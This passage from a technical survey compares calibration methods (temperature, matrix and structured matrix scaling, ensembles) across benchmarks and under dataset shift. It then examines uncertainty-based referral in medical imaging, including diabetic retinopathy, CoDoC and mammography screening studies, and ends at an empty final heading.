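To combine the experiments, they computed win rates. If $s_i$ is the score of method $i$ in one experiment with $m$ methods, its win rate there is

$$\text{winrate}(i) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\mathbb{1}(s_i > s_j),$$

the share of competitors that it beats. They then averaged this over all the experiments in a benchmark. The uncalibrated model counts as one of the competitors, so a method that beats 15 of its 19 competitors has a win rate of 0.79. Without ties, the average win rate is always 0.5.

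Win rates keep a few large gains from dominating the result, but a negligible lead counts as much as a large one. The table therefore also includes the average improvement in Brier score.

| Benchmark | Leading methods | Win rate | Uncalibrated model's win rate | Brier improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo, two classes | Quadratic, spline, beta | About 0.6 | About 0.5 | 0.003–0.004 |
| TabArena, two classes | Quadratic, spline, beta | Above 0.7 | Below 0.5 | 0.002–0.003 |
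| Vision, two classes | Platt scaling | Above 0.8 | Below 0.2 | 0.034 |
| TabRepo, more classes | Structured matrix scaling | About 0.7 | Below 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Vision, more classes | Structured matrix scaling | About 0.95 | Below 0.2 | 0.052 |

For two classes, Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. Quadratic scaling also adds a multiple of the squared logit, and beta calibration gives separate weights to the logarithms of the two class probabilities.

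### Where the scores cluster

On TabRepo's two-class tasks, no method consistently beat the uncalibrated model. The eight best methods improved the Brier score by an average of 0.0030 to 0.0036, but all of their 95% confidence intervals included zero. The results are clustered, and most methods differ too little for the choice among them to matter much.

On TabArena's two-class tasks, the improvements are more consistent but no larger. If the Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, correcting an error of 0.05 in every forecast would improve the score by 0.0025. On the multiclass tasks, the largest average improvement was only 0.0003.

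On ImageNet, ensemble temperature scaling had a win rate of almost 1.0. It mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for every class. Despite that win rate, its average improvement was only 0.001 larger than that of ordinary temperature scaling (0.0042 against 0.0032). Ordinary temperature scaling improved log loss more, by 0.040 against 0.026. These results support using temperature scaling on ImageNet networks like the one in the nineteen-method study.

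A method with a high average improvement can also have a mediocre win rate. On TabRepo's multiclass tasks, CatBoost had the largest average improvement (0.0065), but structured matrix scaling, which averaged 0.0063, won more often. A few large gains may have raised CatBoost's average.

The smaller multiclass vision tasks show no such clustering. Nearly every method improved on the original networks, by very different amounts.

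### Structured matrix scaling

Structured matrix scaling had the best average win rate across the three smaller multiclass benchmarks. It extends three older methods. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the logarithms of the model's probabilities for $K$ classes.

| Method | New probabilities | Fitted numbers | With 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}/T)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | $\text{softmax}(\text{diag}(\mathbf{a})\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b})$ | $2K$ | 200 |
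| Matrix scaling | $\text{softmax}(W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b})$ | $K(K+1)$ | 10,100 |

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every class. Vector scaling can correct a network that is too confident about cats but not about dogs. Matrix scaling can also use the probability of one class to adjust another, for example by lowering the probability of "cat" more when "dog" is a close second.

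*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simple correction can be wrong even in an idealized case. If each class's logits follow a normal distribution with the same spread and correlations, the exact correction is a form of matrix scaling. If the spreads differ, it also needs squared terms. For example, when one of two classes has much more variable logits, extreme logits in either direction can be evidence for that class, and no single temperature can represent this. Real networks' logits need not be normally distributed, but the example explains why extra flexibility could help. The paper leaves out the squared terms because, with $K$ classes, they would require fitting about $K^3$ numbers, which is too many when $K$ is large.

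Matrix scaling's weakness is overfitting. With 100 classes and 5,000 calibration images, it would have about two fitted numbers per image, so it could easily fit accidents of that sample. Structured matrix scaling has just as many numbers but penalizes large values, a technique called regularization. It applies temperature scaling first, then uses the weight matrix

$$W = I + \text{diag}(\mathbf{v}) + M,$$

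where $I$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, $\mathbf{v}$ adjusts each class separately, and $M$ contains the adjustments between classes. With $n$ calibration examples, fitting minimizes

$$\text{log loss} + \frac{K}{n}\|\mathbf{b}\|^2 + \frac{K}{n}\|\mathbf{v}\|^2 + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\|M\|^2.$$

With 100 classes and 5,000 examples, the penalty weight is 0.02 for the class adjustments and 1.98 for the adjustments between classes. The penalties weaken as the number of examples grows, which lets the method make finer corrections. When data is scarce, they push all the adjustments towards zero, so the method behaves much like temperature scaling.

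The CIFAR-100 results show how much these penalties matter. The table gives the change in log loss, so negative values are improvements. Dirichlet calibration is an earlier version of matrix scaling with different penalties.

| Network (layers) | Temperature | Vector | Structured matrix | Dirichlet | Matrix, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (5) | −0.134 | −0.266 | −0.273 | +0.166 | +8.204 |
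| DenseNet (40) | −0.961 | −0.958 | −0.970 | +1.075 | +28.982 |
| ResNet (110) | −0.602 | −0.598 | −0.608 | +0.400 | +35.361 |

Matrix scaling without penalties made the predictions drastically worse, while the structured version did better than temperature scaling on all three networks. Its advantage was tiny for the DenseNet and the ResNet, which fits Guo and colleagues' view that one number can correct most of the miscalibration in such networks. For LeNet, its improvement was twice that of temperature scaling.

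CalArena's multiclass vision tasks gave similar results. Structured matrix scaling improved the average Brier score by 0.052 and temperature scaling by 0.041, while plain matrix scaling worsened it by 0.101. Structured matrix scaling and temperature scaling were closer on ECE, with improvements of 0.089 and 0.086.

The Brier scores reflect calibration error that ECE largely misses. Temperature scaling leaves refinement error unchanged, and no post-hoc method can lower it. Apart from chance variation in the test data, the structured method's lead of 0.011 must therefore come from reducing calibration error that temperature scaling left behind. Much of that error is presumably outside the top class. Methods can thus have similar ECEs even when one is clearly better, and a low ECE after temperature scaling doesn't rule out further improvement in calibration.

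Some caution is warranted because Berta and colleagues designed both the benchmark and its most successful multiclass method. They had also searched for good penalty settings on TabRepo, but the settings they found on half of the datasets did no better than simple defaults on the other half, so they kept the defaults. This makes it less likely that they tuned the method to the benchmark. The method's clearest win was also on vision data, which they did not use in the search.

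The comparison with Dirichlet calibration is less fair. Its designers recommend tuning the penalties for each dataset, but CalArena runs every method with fixed settings because tuning the slower ones would take too much computation. Dirichlet calibration might do considerably better with tuning, and so might other methods, including the structured one.

### Binning against smooth functions

Methods that fit smooth functions generally beat those that use bins. On TabRepo's two-class tasks, histogram binning with equal numbers of examples per bin improved ECE the most, by 0.024, but had the worst Brier score, 0.004 worse than with no calibration. Binning methods do well on ECE because they match predictions to average outcomes within bins, which is what ECE measures. They also remove differences between predictions in the same bin, and ECE doesn't penalise that loss.

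Berta and colleagues also compare isotonic regression with a centred version. Isotonic regression fits a staircase, which maps many different probabilities to the same value. The centred version joins the middles of the steps with straight lines, which keeps most of those probabilities distinct. It had the better average Brier improvement on all four tabular benchmarks and did less damage on ImageNet. The smoother version is therefore a good default, although ordinary isotonic regression did slightly better on the two smaller vision benchmarks (0.030 against 0.026 with two classes).

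Seemingly minor details of a method can matter as much as its type. Platt scaling improved the Brier score on two-class vision tasks by 0.034 when applied to logits, but by only 0.011 when applied to probabilities, as in the popular software library scikit-learn.

General-purpose classifiers mostly did worse than methods designed for calibration. One of them, CatBoost, did better on TabRepo's two-class tasks when Berta and colleagues used shallower decision trees and required that a higher original probability never lead to a lower calibrated one. Both changes limit how closely CatBoost can fit noise in the calibration data, much like the penalties in structured matrix scaling.

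The number of classes also affects which method works best. Many two-class methods handle more classes by calibrating each one against all the others and then rescaling the results to sum to one. Spline calibration used this way beat structured matrix scaling more often than not on TabRepo datasets with three classes, but lost its lead as datasets with more classes were added. On ImageNet, this approach made predictions worse with every method except Platt scaling. Berta and colleagues did not test structured matrix scaling on ImageNet because fitting the full matrix would require estimating about a million parameters. A simpler version without adjustments between classes improved the Brier score there by almost the same amount as temperature scaling.

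CalArena includes far fewer experiments on vision (41) than on tabular data (1,750). Its rankings are based on the probabilities of all classes, so a user who needs only the top class's confidence might prefer a different method. It includes no language models, and only a few of its methods would be practical for calibrating predictions of the next word or word fragment, because there are so many possible outputs.

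## Whether uncertainty scores hold when the data change

When the data change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera lens gets dirty, a network may become both less well calibrated and worse at assigning higher uncertainty to its mistakes than to its correct predictions.

### Corrupted images in 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large test of whether uncertainty scores hold when the data change in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then made 80 altered versions of each test set by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperatures on clean images. Their deep ensembles had ten networks with different random starting weights.

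The table shows the median ECE over the altered test sets, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

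Under mild corruption, the methods had similarly low ECE, but the differences between them grew as severity increased. Methods that score similarly on clean images can therefore still differ greatly on corrupted ones.

Temperature scaling still helped on average with images, but it raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 on a dataset of online advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in that dataset by replacing some of the categories that describe each advertisement with random ones.

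Ensembles probably did best on images because their members disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose each of five networks gives its own answer a probability of 0.95 in a two-class problem. If all five agree, the average is 0.95. If three choose one class and two choose the other, the average for the majority's class falls to 0.59. A temperature fitted on clean images can't adjust for this disagreement. Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether ensembles did better just because they are larger. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or severe corruption. Five members gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

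Even ensembles did poorly on a test that mixed DNA sequences from ten familiar classes of bacteria with sequences from 60 unfamiliar ones. When the best method gave a confidence of 0.9 or more, fewer than 65% of its predictions were right.

### Corruption in the nineteen-method study

Mucsányi and colleagues used the same families of corruption, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10C. On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest severity, while correctness AUROC stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis, which ranked mistakes badly even on clean images. On CIFAR-10C, accuracy fell by a similar amount, but AUROC fell too.

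They suggest that ImageNet's wide range of natural photographs makes uncertainty estimates more robust, and describe scaling to a larger dataset as the solution. This is plausible, but the two experiments differed in more than the dataset.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They note that the gain from abstaining, measured as AUAC minus accuracy, increased with severity on ImageNet, but the largest possible gain also rises, from 0.190 at an accuracy of 0.785 to 0.347 at 0.25. The gain can therefore grow considerably even if the uncertainty scores rank predictions no better.

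The ECE results under shift cover only the mildest corruption. On CIFAR-10, the baseline and the shallow ensemble became much worse calibrated. On ImageNet, ECE remained stable, and it improved for EDL and the shallow ensemble. This can happen when a network is underconfident on clean images, because a drop in accuracy then brings accuracy closer to confidence. The log score for forecasts of correctness is better evidence for ImageNet. It stayed roughly constant across all severities, and a large rise in overconfidence would normally have worsened it.

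Training a method on one level of corruption did not make it reliable at other levels. Mahalanobis, which was trained on images at severity two, was the best at detecting corrupted images at that level. Shallow and deep ensembles did better at severity three, and Mahalanobis did worse than the cross-entropy baseline at severities four and five.

### Why a stable ranking does not make a threshold safe

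A deployed system usually accepts predictions above a fixed confidence threshold. Let $r$ be the network's error rate, $w$ the share of wrong predictions that pass the threshold, and $c$ the share of right ones that pass. The error rate among accepted predictions is

$$\frac{r w}{r w + (1-r)c}.$$

Unlike AUROC, this rate depends on how many predictions are wrong. In an invented example with 1,000 images, 80% of correct predictions and 10% of wrong ones pass the threshold on clean images.

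| | Clean images | Shifted images, same scores | Shifted images, higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 800 | 250 | 250 |
| Wrong predictions | 200 | 750 | 750 |
| Right and accepted | 640 | 200 | 225 |
| Wrong and accepted | 20 | 75 | 150 |
| Coverage | 66.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Error rate among accepted | 3% | 27% | 40% |

In the second column, right and wrong predictions each have the same score distribution as before, so AUROC is unchanged. The system abstains much more often, but the error rate among accepted predictions still rises ninefold because there are so many more mistakes. In the last column, every confidence score has also risen without changing the order, so AUROC is still the same, but more mistakes pass the threshold.

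To return to an error rate of 3%, the operator would need a threshold that a correct prediction is 96 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, compared with eight times on clean images. Finding that threshold would require labelled examples of the shifted images, and there may not be one that accepts a useful number of predictions.

If predictions at every confidence level above 0.9 stayed calibrated, a fixed threshold of 0.9 would accept predictions of which at most 10% were wrong on average, however much overall accuracy fell. Stable AUROC on ImageNet-C doesn't guarantee this calibration, so it is good news for someone who can reset the threshold but not enough to make a fixed one safe.

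### New hospitals, cameras and classes

Corruptions are easy to produce, but many real changes in data don't resemble them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence scores under several kinds of shift. The table gives its results for ordinary softmax confidence with convolutional networks, before and after each shift. The shifted test set of BREEDS, the regrouped version of ImageNet, contains only varieties of each class that the network didn't see in training.

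| Change | Accuracy | Correctness AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 0.762 → 0.732 | 0.891 → 0.903 | 0.14 → 0.11 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.940 → 0.739 | 0.892 → 0.712 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| New varieties of known categories (BREEDS) | 0.927 → 0.636 | 0.938 → 0.780 | 0.03 → 0.22 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.943 → 0.728 | 0.937 → 0.865 | 0.03 → 0.16 |

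The new camera locations did little harm. At the new hospital and on BREEDS, however, the network made more mistakes, and its uncertainty scores became worse at separating them from correct predictions. BREEDS is especially relevant to the ImageNet-C result because its photographs come from ImageNet. A Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet did no better. Its AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.782, so pretraining on a wide range of photographs doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

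A method's performance on familiar data could also be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. On tissue images from familiar hospitals, a Vision Transformer with Monte Carlo dropout had a slightly lower (better) area under the error-coverage curve than one without it. At the new hospital, its area was 0.304, compared with 0.063 for the network without dropout. A hospital that chose between them on familiar data would therefore have picked the one that did much worse on the new data. The two networks used different learning rates, so dropout may not have been the cause.

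When an image belongs to a class the network has never seen, every answer it can give is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues tested whether confidence was lower on such images than on correct predictions for known classes. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs often did best when the new images came from an entirely different dataset, but they lost this advantage under subtler changes. For a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images from TinyImageNet, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.953 for softmax confidence. At separating mistakes from correct predictions on images from a new hospital, Mahalanobis scored 0.682 and softmax 0.786.

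No method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of changes. This result extends the evidence of clustering to some natural shifts, though the comparison covered fewer methods than the nineteen-method study. It is not evidence of a ceiling, because softmax confidence did badly in several of these tests.

Jaeger and colleagues also found a practical reason why earlier studies may have underestimated softmax. Very confident networks produce probabilities so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of them to exactly 1, which creates ties. On clean CIFAR-10 images, these ties lowered a Vision Transformer's AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. Using 64-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the rounding.

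### Bayesian methods on natural shifts

Bayesian methods average over many plausible settings of a network's weights, and in theory become less confident when those settings give different predictions. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested these methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection for studying how data change in real applications. The test data included wildlife photographs from new locations, satellite images from different years and reviews by new customers.

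Seligmann and colleagues used a signed version of ECE to tell overconfidence from underconfidence. It drops the absolute value, so binning no longer affects the score, which equals overall accuracy minus average confidence. For the ten invented predictions from the first section, it is $0.60 - 0.82 = -0.22$, and the negative sign means overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so they also reported ordinary ECE.

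Ensembles of convolutional networks were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single networks, even when all the members started from the same pretrained checkpoint and differed initially only in their last layers. An ensemble can therefore still have an advantage when its members share a checkpoint, as those in the nineteen-method study did.

The same approach failed on the two text tasks, where ensembles of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members started so close together that they learned nearly the same solution, but acknowledge that the problem may be specific to DistilBERT. A shared starting point can't be the whole explanation, since the convolutional ensembles had one too.

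Ensembling mainly lowered confidence, which helped overconfident models but tended to make well-calibrated ones underconfident. The Laplace approximation, which had the best ECE on clean ImageNet in the nineteen-method study, was also inconsistent. It was the best calibrated single-model method on wildlife photographs, but tended to be overconfident on satellite and cell images, where it was less accurate than most other methods.

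Seligmann and colleagues left the tissue dataset out of their main comparison because they attributed much of the drop in performance on the new hospital's images to batch normalization. Batch normalization may explain part of the fall in AUROC that Jaeger and colleagues found with a ResNet, but probably not all of it, because AUROC also fell from 0.981 to 0.786 for a Vision Transformer, which doesn't use batch normalization.

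### Calibration under shift in 2025

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied calibration on a larger scale in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models for eight tasks with natural shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, retinal images from different places and tissue slides with different stains. Some networks started from random weights and others from foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2.

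The fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data, regardless of calibration method. In a further experiment, the improvement came from pretraining rather than model size. However, foundation models train on very broad data, so some of the "shifted" photographs may have resembled their training data.

For single networks, the most effective remedy was adding unrelated images to the calibration data. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, equal to about 10% of the data's size. The textures had nothing to do with the tasks, but they improved calibration under shift even for medical images. With these images added, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as a recent method designed for shifted data.

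The improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar data. Suppose a network has 90% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.90 on familiar images, but 70% accuracy and a confidence of 0.84 on shifted ones. If exposure to outliers lowers the two confidences to 0.83 and 0.75, the gap on shifted images shrinks from 0.14 to 0.05, but a gap of 0.07 appears on familiar images. Which error matters more to a user depends on how often the data will shift.

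Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three networks. Calibrating each member before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted data, while calibrating the finished ensemble gave lower ECE on familiar data in five of the eight tasks. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated networks makes the ensemble slightly underconfident on familiar images, so it is less overconfident when accuracy drops after a shift. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes that initial underconfidence.

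Outlier exposure often made ensembles worse on both kinds of data, perhaps because it lowered their confidence too far. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member first. These experiments measured ECE and the Brier score but not abstention, so they don't show how many mistakes would pass a fixed threshold.

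### Guarantees for thresholds

*ShiftGuard* (2026) chooses a threshold for accepting an image classifier's predictions, using a statistical bound on the error rate among those accepted. It tries thresholds from a list fixed in advance and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound for each, which is an upper limit on the error rate based on the number of mistakes observed. For example, if a threshold accepts 100 calibration images without a mistake, the 95% upper limit is about 3%. Trying ten thresholds makes it more likely that one looks good by luck, and a standard correction for this raises the limit to about 5%.

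Such guarantees assume that future data resemble the calibration data. Jaeger and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind on CIFAR-100 with a maximum error rate of 15%. The error rate among accepted predictions stayed near or below the limit on ordinary test images but exceeded it on corrupted ones. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) reports the same kind of failure when signals come from new groups. Based on a controlled comparison, it attributes the excess errors to the broken assumption rather than to the rules for choosing a threshold. Setting a cautious threshold for each group reduces the problem but has a drawback.

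Rabanser and Papernot list several responses to shift, including statistical tests that compare new inputs with old ones, adapting the network, and reweighting the calibration data so that examples resembling the new inputs count more. Reweighting can't help much if the calibration data contain nothing similar, as with a new class. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls changes in the inputs a "critical yet underexplored" problem for abstention.

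### Which changes researchers have tested

The evidence is uneven across the kinds of change that a deployed classifier might meet.

| Change | Data in these studies | What remains largely untested |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | Accepted errors at a fixed threshold for most methods |
| New hospital, scanner or stain | Tissue slides, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal images | Ranking of mistakes by most of the nineteen methods |
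| New camera location | Wildlife photographs | Other uses of cameras, such as driving |
| New variety of a known class | BREEDS and similar datasets | Most evidential and distance-based methods |
| New class | House numbers, small photographs, wildlife | New classes that appear along with other changes |

Mucsányi and colleagues tested their methods only on corrupted images, so their claim about deployment has little support for natural shifts. EDL and PostNet kept their lead in correctness AUROC at every severity on ImageNet-C, but none of the studies of natural shifts tested either method. Shifts can also occur together. A new hospital may have a different scanner, different patients and diseases that were absent from the training data, and a method that handles each change alone may still fail when they occur together.

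## Medical systems that refer uncertain cases to people

Medical imaging is a good test of whether uncertainty scores are ready for deployment, because a score can determine whether a doctor looks at a case. Whether patients benefit depends on the referral threshold and on how well doctors handle the cases they receive.

### When to refer a case

Suppose a wrong prediction costs 20 and a referral costs 1. If $p$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong, accepting it has an expected cost of $20p$. Accepting is cheaper when $20p < 1$, so the system should accept only when $p$ is below 0.05. In general, it should accept when

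$$p < \frac{\text{cost of a referral}}{\text{cost of an error}}.$$

A good ranking isn't enough to apply this rule. For example, among 1,000 scans, 800 might have a 1% chance of a wrong prediction and 200 a 20% chance. Three networks could rank these scans identically but assign them different probabilities of error.

| Network | Stated chance of error (800 scans, 200 scans) | Referrals | Expected mistakes | Total cost |
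|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.01, 0.20 | 200 | 8 | 360 |
| Overconfident | 0.002, 0.04 | 0 | 48 | 960 |
| Underconfident | 0.06, 0.50 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

All three networks have the same correctness AUROC and AUAC. A hospital could make the two badly calibrated ones usable by using labelled scans to find a better threshold, which amounts to calibrating the score at the one point that determines which scans are referred.

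The rule changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Let $f$ be the probability of disease, and suppose a missed disease has a loss of 100, a false alarm 5 and a referral 1. Calling the patient healthy has a lower expected loss than referring when $100f < 1$, or $f < 0.01$. Calling the patient ill has a lower expected loss than referring when $5(1-f) < 1$, or $f > 0.80$. A patient with a 5% chance of disease should therefore see a doctor, even though "healthy" is 95% likely to be right. A single threshold on softmax confidence or entropy can't produce this rule, because each measure has the same value at a 5% and a 95% chance of disease.

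Doctors also make mistakes, so if a doctor would be wrong on the case with probability $h$, the system should accept its own prediction when $20p < 1 + 20h$. Raising $h$ from 0 to 0.10 raises the limit on $p$ from 0.05 to 0.15, so some uncertain cases are not worth referring because doctors find them hard too.

### Certifying a threshold on held-out cases

Once a hospital has fixed a threshold, it can check it on labelled cases that played no part in training the network or choosing the threshold. If the true error rate among accepted cases is $q$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ of them is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ that makes this chance 5%:

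$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The bound is about 1% with no errors in 300 accepted cases, and would be about 2.6% with three. It holds only for patients and equipment like those in the held-out set.

A 1% error rate may mean very little when a disease is rare. In breast screening, roughly 9 women in 1,000 have cancer, so a system that called everyone healthy would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The hospital needs a bound on the share of cancers missed. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses at most 5% of them, the hospital would have to test it on 59 cancers with no misses, which would take about 6,600 screening exams.

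### Retinal scans from two countries

An early benchmark tested referral on the task of detecting sight-threatening diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50s on 35,126 US images. They tested twelve methods on 42,670 other US images and on 2,929 images from India, taken with different equipment. For each method, they removed the images with the most uncertain predictions, as if referring them to an expert, and scored the network on the rest.

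The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the methods. Mean-field variational inference learns a separate normal distribution for each weight, and each ensemble has three members.

| Method | US: no referral | US: half referred | India: no referral | India: half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6 | 95.9 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
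| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7 | 94.5 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 97.2 | 87.5 | 92.4 |
| Ensemble with dropout | 91.6 | 97.8 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| Ensemble with mean-field inference | 87.8 | 95.4 | 87.0 | 93.7 |

The ensemble with dropout was the best method on the US images, with or without referral. On the Indian images, referring half of them raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points, hardly better than referring at random. Mean-field inference looked like a poor choice on the US images, but referral raised its accuracy by 8 points on the Indian ones.

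The usual measure of diagnostic quality did not reveal this. It is also an AUC, in this case the probability that a diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a healthy one. Without referral, all twelve methods had a higher AUC on the Indian images than on the US ones. Nearly all met the British National Health Service's minimum standard on the Indian images, but only the dropout methods met it on the US images.

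After referral of half the Indian images, accuracy rose for all twelve methods, but AUC fell for nine. Band and colleagues concluded that referring by uncertainty actively hurt performance. This is too strong given the rise in accuracy, because AUC can fall even when referral prevents most mistakes. Suppose a network ranks 95 of 100 diseased eyes above all 100 healthy eyes and the other 5 below them, for an AUC of 0.95. It classifies 30 of the diseased eyes as healthy, including those 5. If it refers 90 of the 95 well-ranked diseased eyes, including the other 25 it had missed, AUC drops to 0.5, but the number of missed diseased eyes drops from 30 to 5. Those 5 are still a serious problem, since no doctor will look at them.

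In a second test, the networks were trained on images with at most moderate disease and then tested on 3,524 severe cases. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy when it referred about half the images, nearly 20 percentage points fewer than the ordinary network needed. Mean-field inference, the best method for new patients in another country, did worse than the ordinary network. A hospital may not know in advance which of these changes it will face.

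### Deferring when the doctor is likely to do better

Band and colleagues scored only the images that the network kept, so doctors' mistakes did not affect the results. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) accounted for these mistakes with a system called CoDoC. It leaves an existing diagnostic AI unchanged and learns which of the AI's scores should send a case to a doctor. Each training case must include the AI's score, the doctor's decision and the true diagnosis.

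If the AI would call a case healthy, sending it to a doctor can catch a disease or cause a false alarm. CoDoC defers at score $z$ when

$$\lambda \, p(z, \text{alarm} \mid \text{ill}) > (1-\lambda) \, p(z, \text{alarm} \mid \text{healthy}).$$

Here $p(z, \text{alarm} \mid \text{ill})$ is how often ill patients have score $z$ and their doctor raises an alarm, and $\lambda$ is the weight on catching disease. When the AI would classify a patient as ill, CoDoC weighs the false alarms a doctor would prevent against the cases of disease a doctor would miss.

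Suppose 1,000 mammograms score just below the AI's threshold, and doctors reviewing them would find 7 cancers but recall 50 healthy women for more tests. If finding one cancer is worth 20 false alarms, finding 7 is worth 140, so the AI should refer these mammograms to doctors. At a lower score, doctors might find only one cancer for the same 50 false alarms, and the AI should decide alone. This comparison leaves out the doctors' time.

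Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on old screening records. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients a test identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears.

| Setting | Doctors alone: sensitivity, specificity | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
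| Tuberculosis, AI from manufacturer 3 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, AI from manufacturer 5 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had cancer. CoDoC matched the detection rate of double reading while lowering recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per exam. Another setting raised sensitivity by 3.4 points but lowered specificity by one point, which on this test set means about 14 more cancers found and about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count the lower specificity as "non-inferior" because they allow a margin of 5 points.

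The US result is uncertain because the test set had only about 30 cancers among its 7,074 exams. A sensitivity of 96.7% means CoDoC found 29 of 30. The true sensitivity could be as low as 85%, by the same kind of calculation as for thresholds.

The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays from Bangladesh and five commercial AI systems. CoDoC significantly improved three of them but not the two strongest. To see whether any rule based on the AI's score could have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC fit a much more flexible rule directly to the test data. Even that rule barely improved on the AI alone. A better uncertainty method can't help much if doctors can add little on the cases it would refer to them.

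The thresholds also need local data. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested the first mammography AI on a new US population, its performance dropped. CoDoC still did better than either the AI or the doctors alone, but it had learned from labelled cases at the new site. All these results are retrospective, and Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, described the medical settings as hypothetical.

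### Mammograms that only AI reads

In a later study, Sarah Verboom and colleagues gave an AI model a separate measure of its own uncertainty and let it decide alone only when it was confident (Radiological Society of North America, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, 2025). Two radiologists read the remaining exams. The study used 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 Dutch women, taken between 2003 and 2018. The researchers set the thresholds using exams from half of the women and tested those thresholds on exams from the other half.

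The AI's uncertainty score was the entropy of its average probability of cancer for the most suspicious region. Its predictions were certain for 38% of the exams. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 for ordinary double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The AI also distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better when its predictions were certain (AUC 0.96) than when they were uncertain (AUC 0.87).

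The AI would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had found. If it read about 7,900 of the test exams alone, one miss gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.6 missed cancers per 1,000 such exams. This is encouraging, but the study is retrospective and comes from one Dutch region. In an interview with the managed care journal AJMC (2025), Verboom said the numbers probably wouldn't apply directly to other countries. In the United States, for example, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is less work to save.

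The share of cancers detected depends on the threshold for referring exams to people. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian study, estimated the effect of different thresholds on 122,969 past exams that an AI system scored from 1 to 10. Double reading of every exam had found cancer in 0.61% of them. If the AI had cleared exams with scores of 1 to 5, the reading workload would have halved and the detection rate would have been 0.60%. Clearing scores of 1 to 9 would have lowered the rate to 0.53%.

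The second step, clearing scores 6 to 9 as well, would have missed about 86 more cancers. If those scores cover roughly 40% of the exams, that is one more missed cancer for every 570 exams that radiologists no longer read. Under the cost rule, the lower threshold is better if missing a cancer is worse than paying for 570 double readings.

### Prospective trials and clinical use

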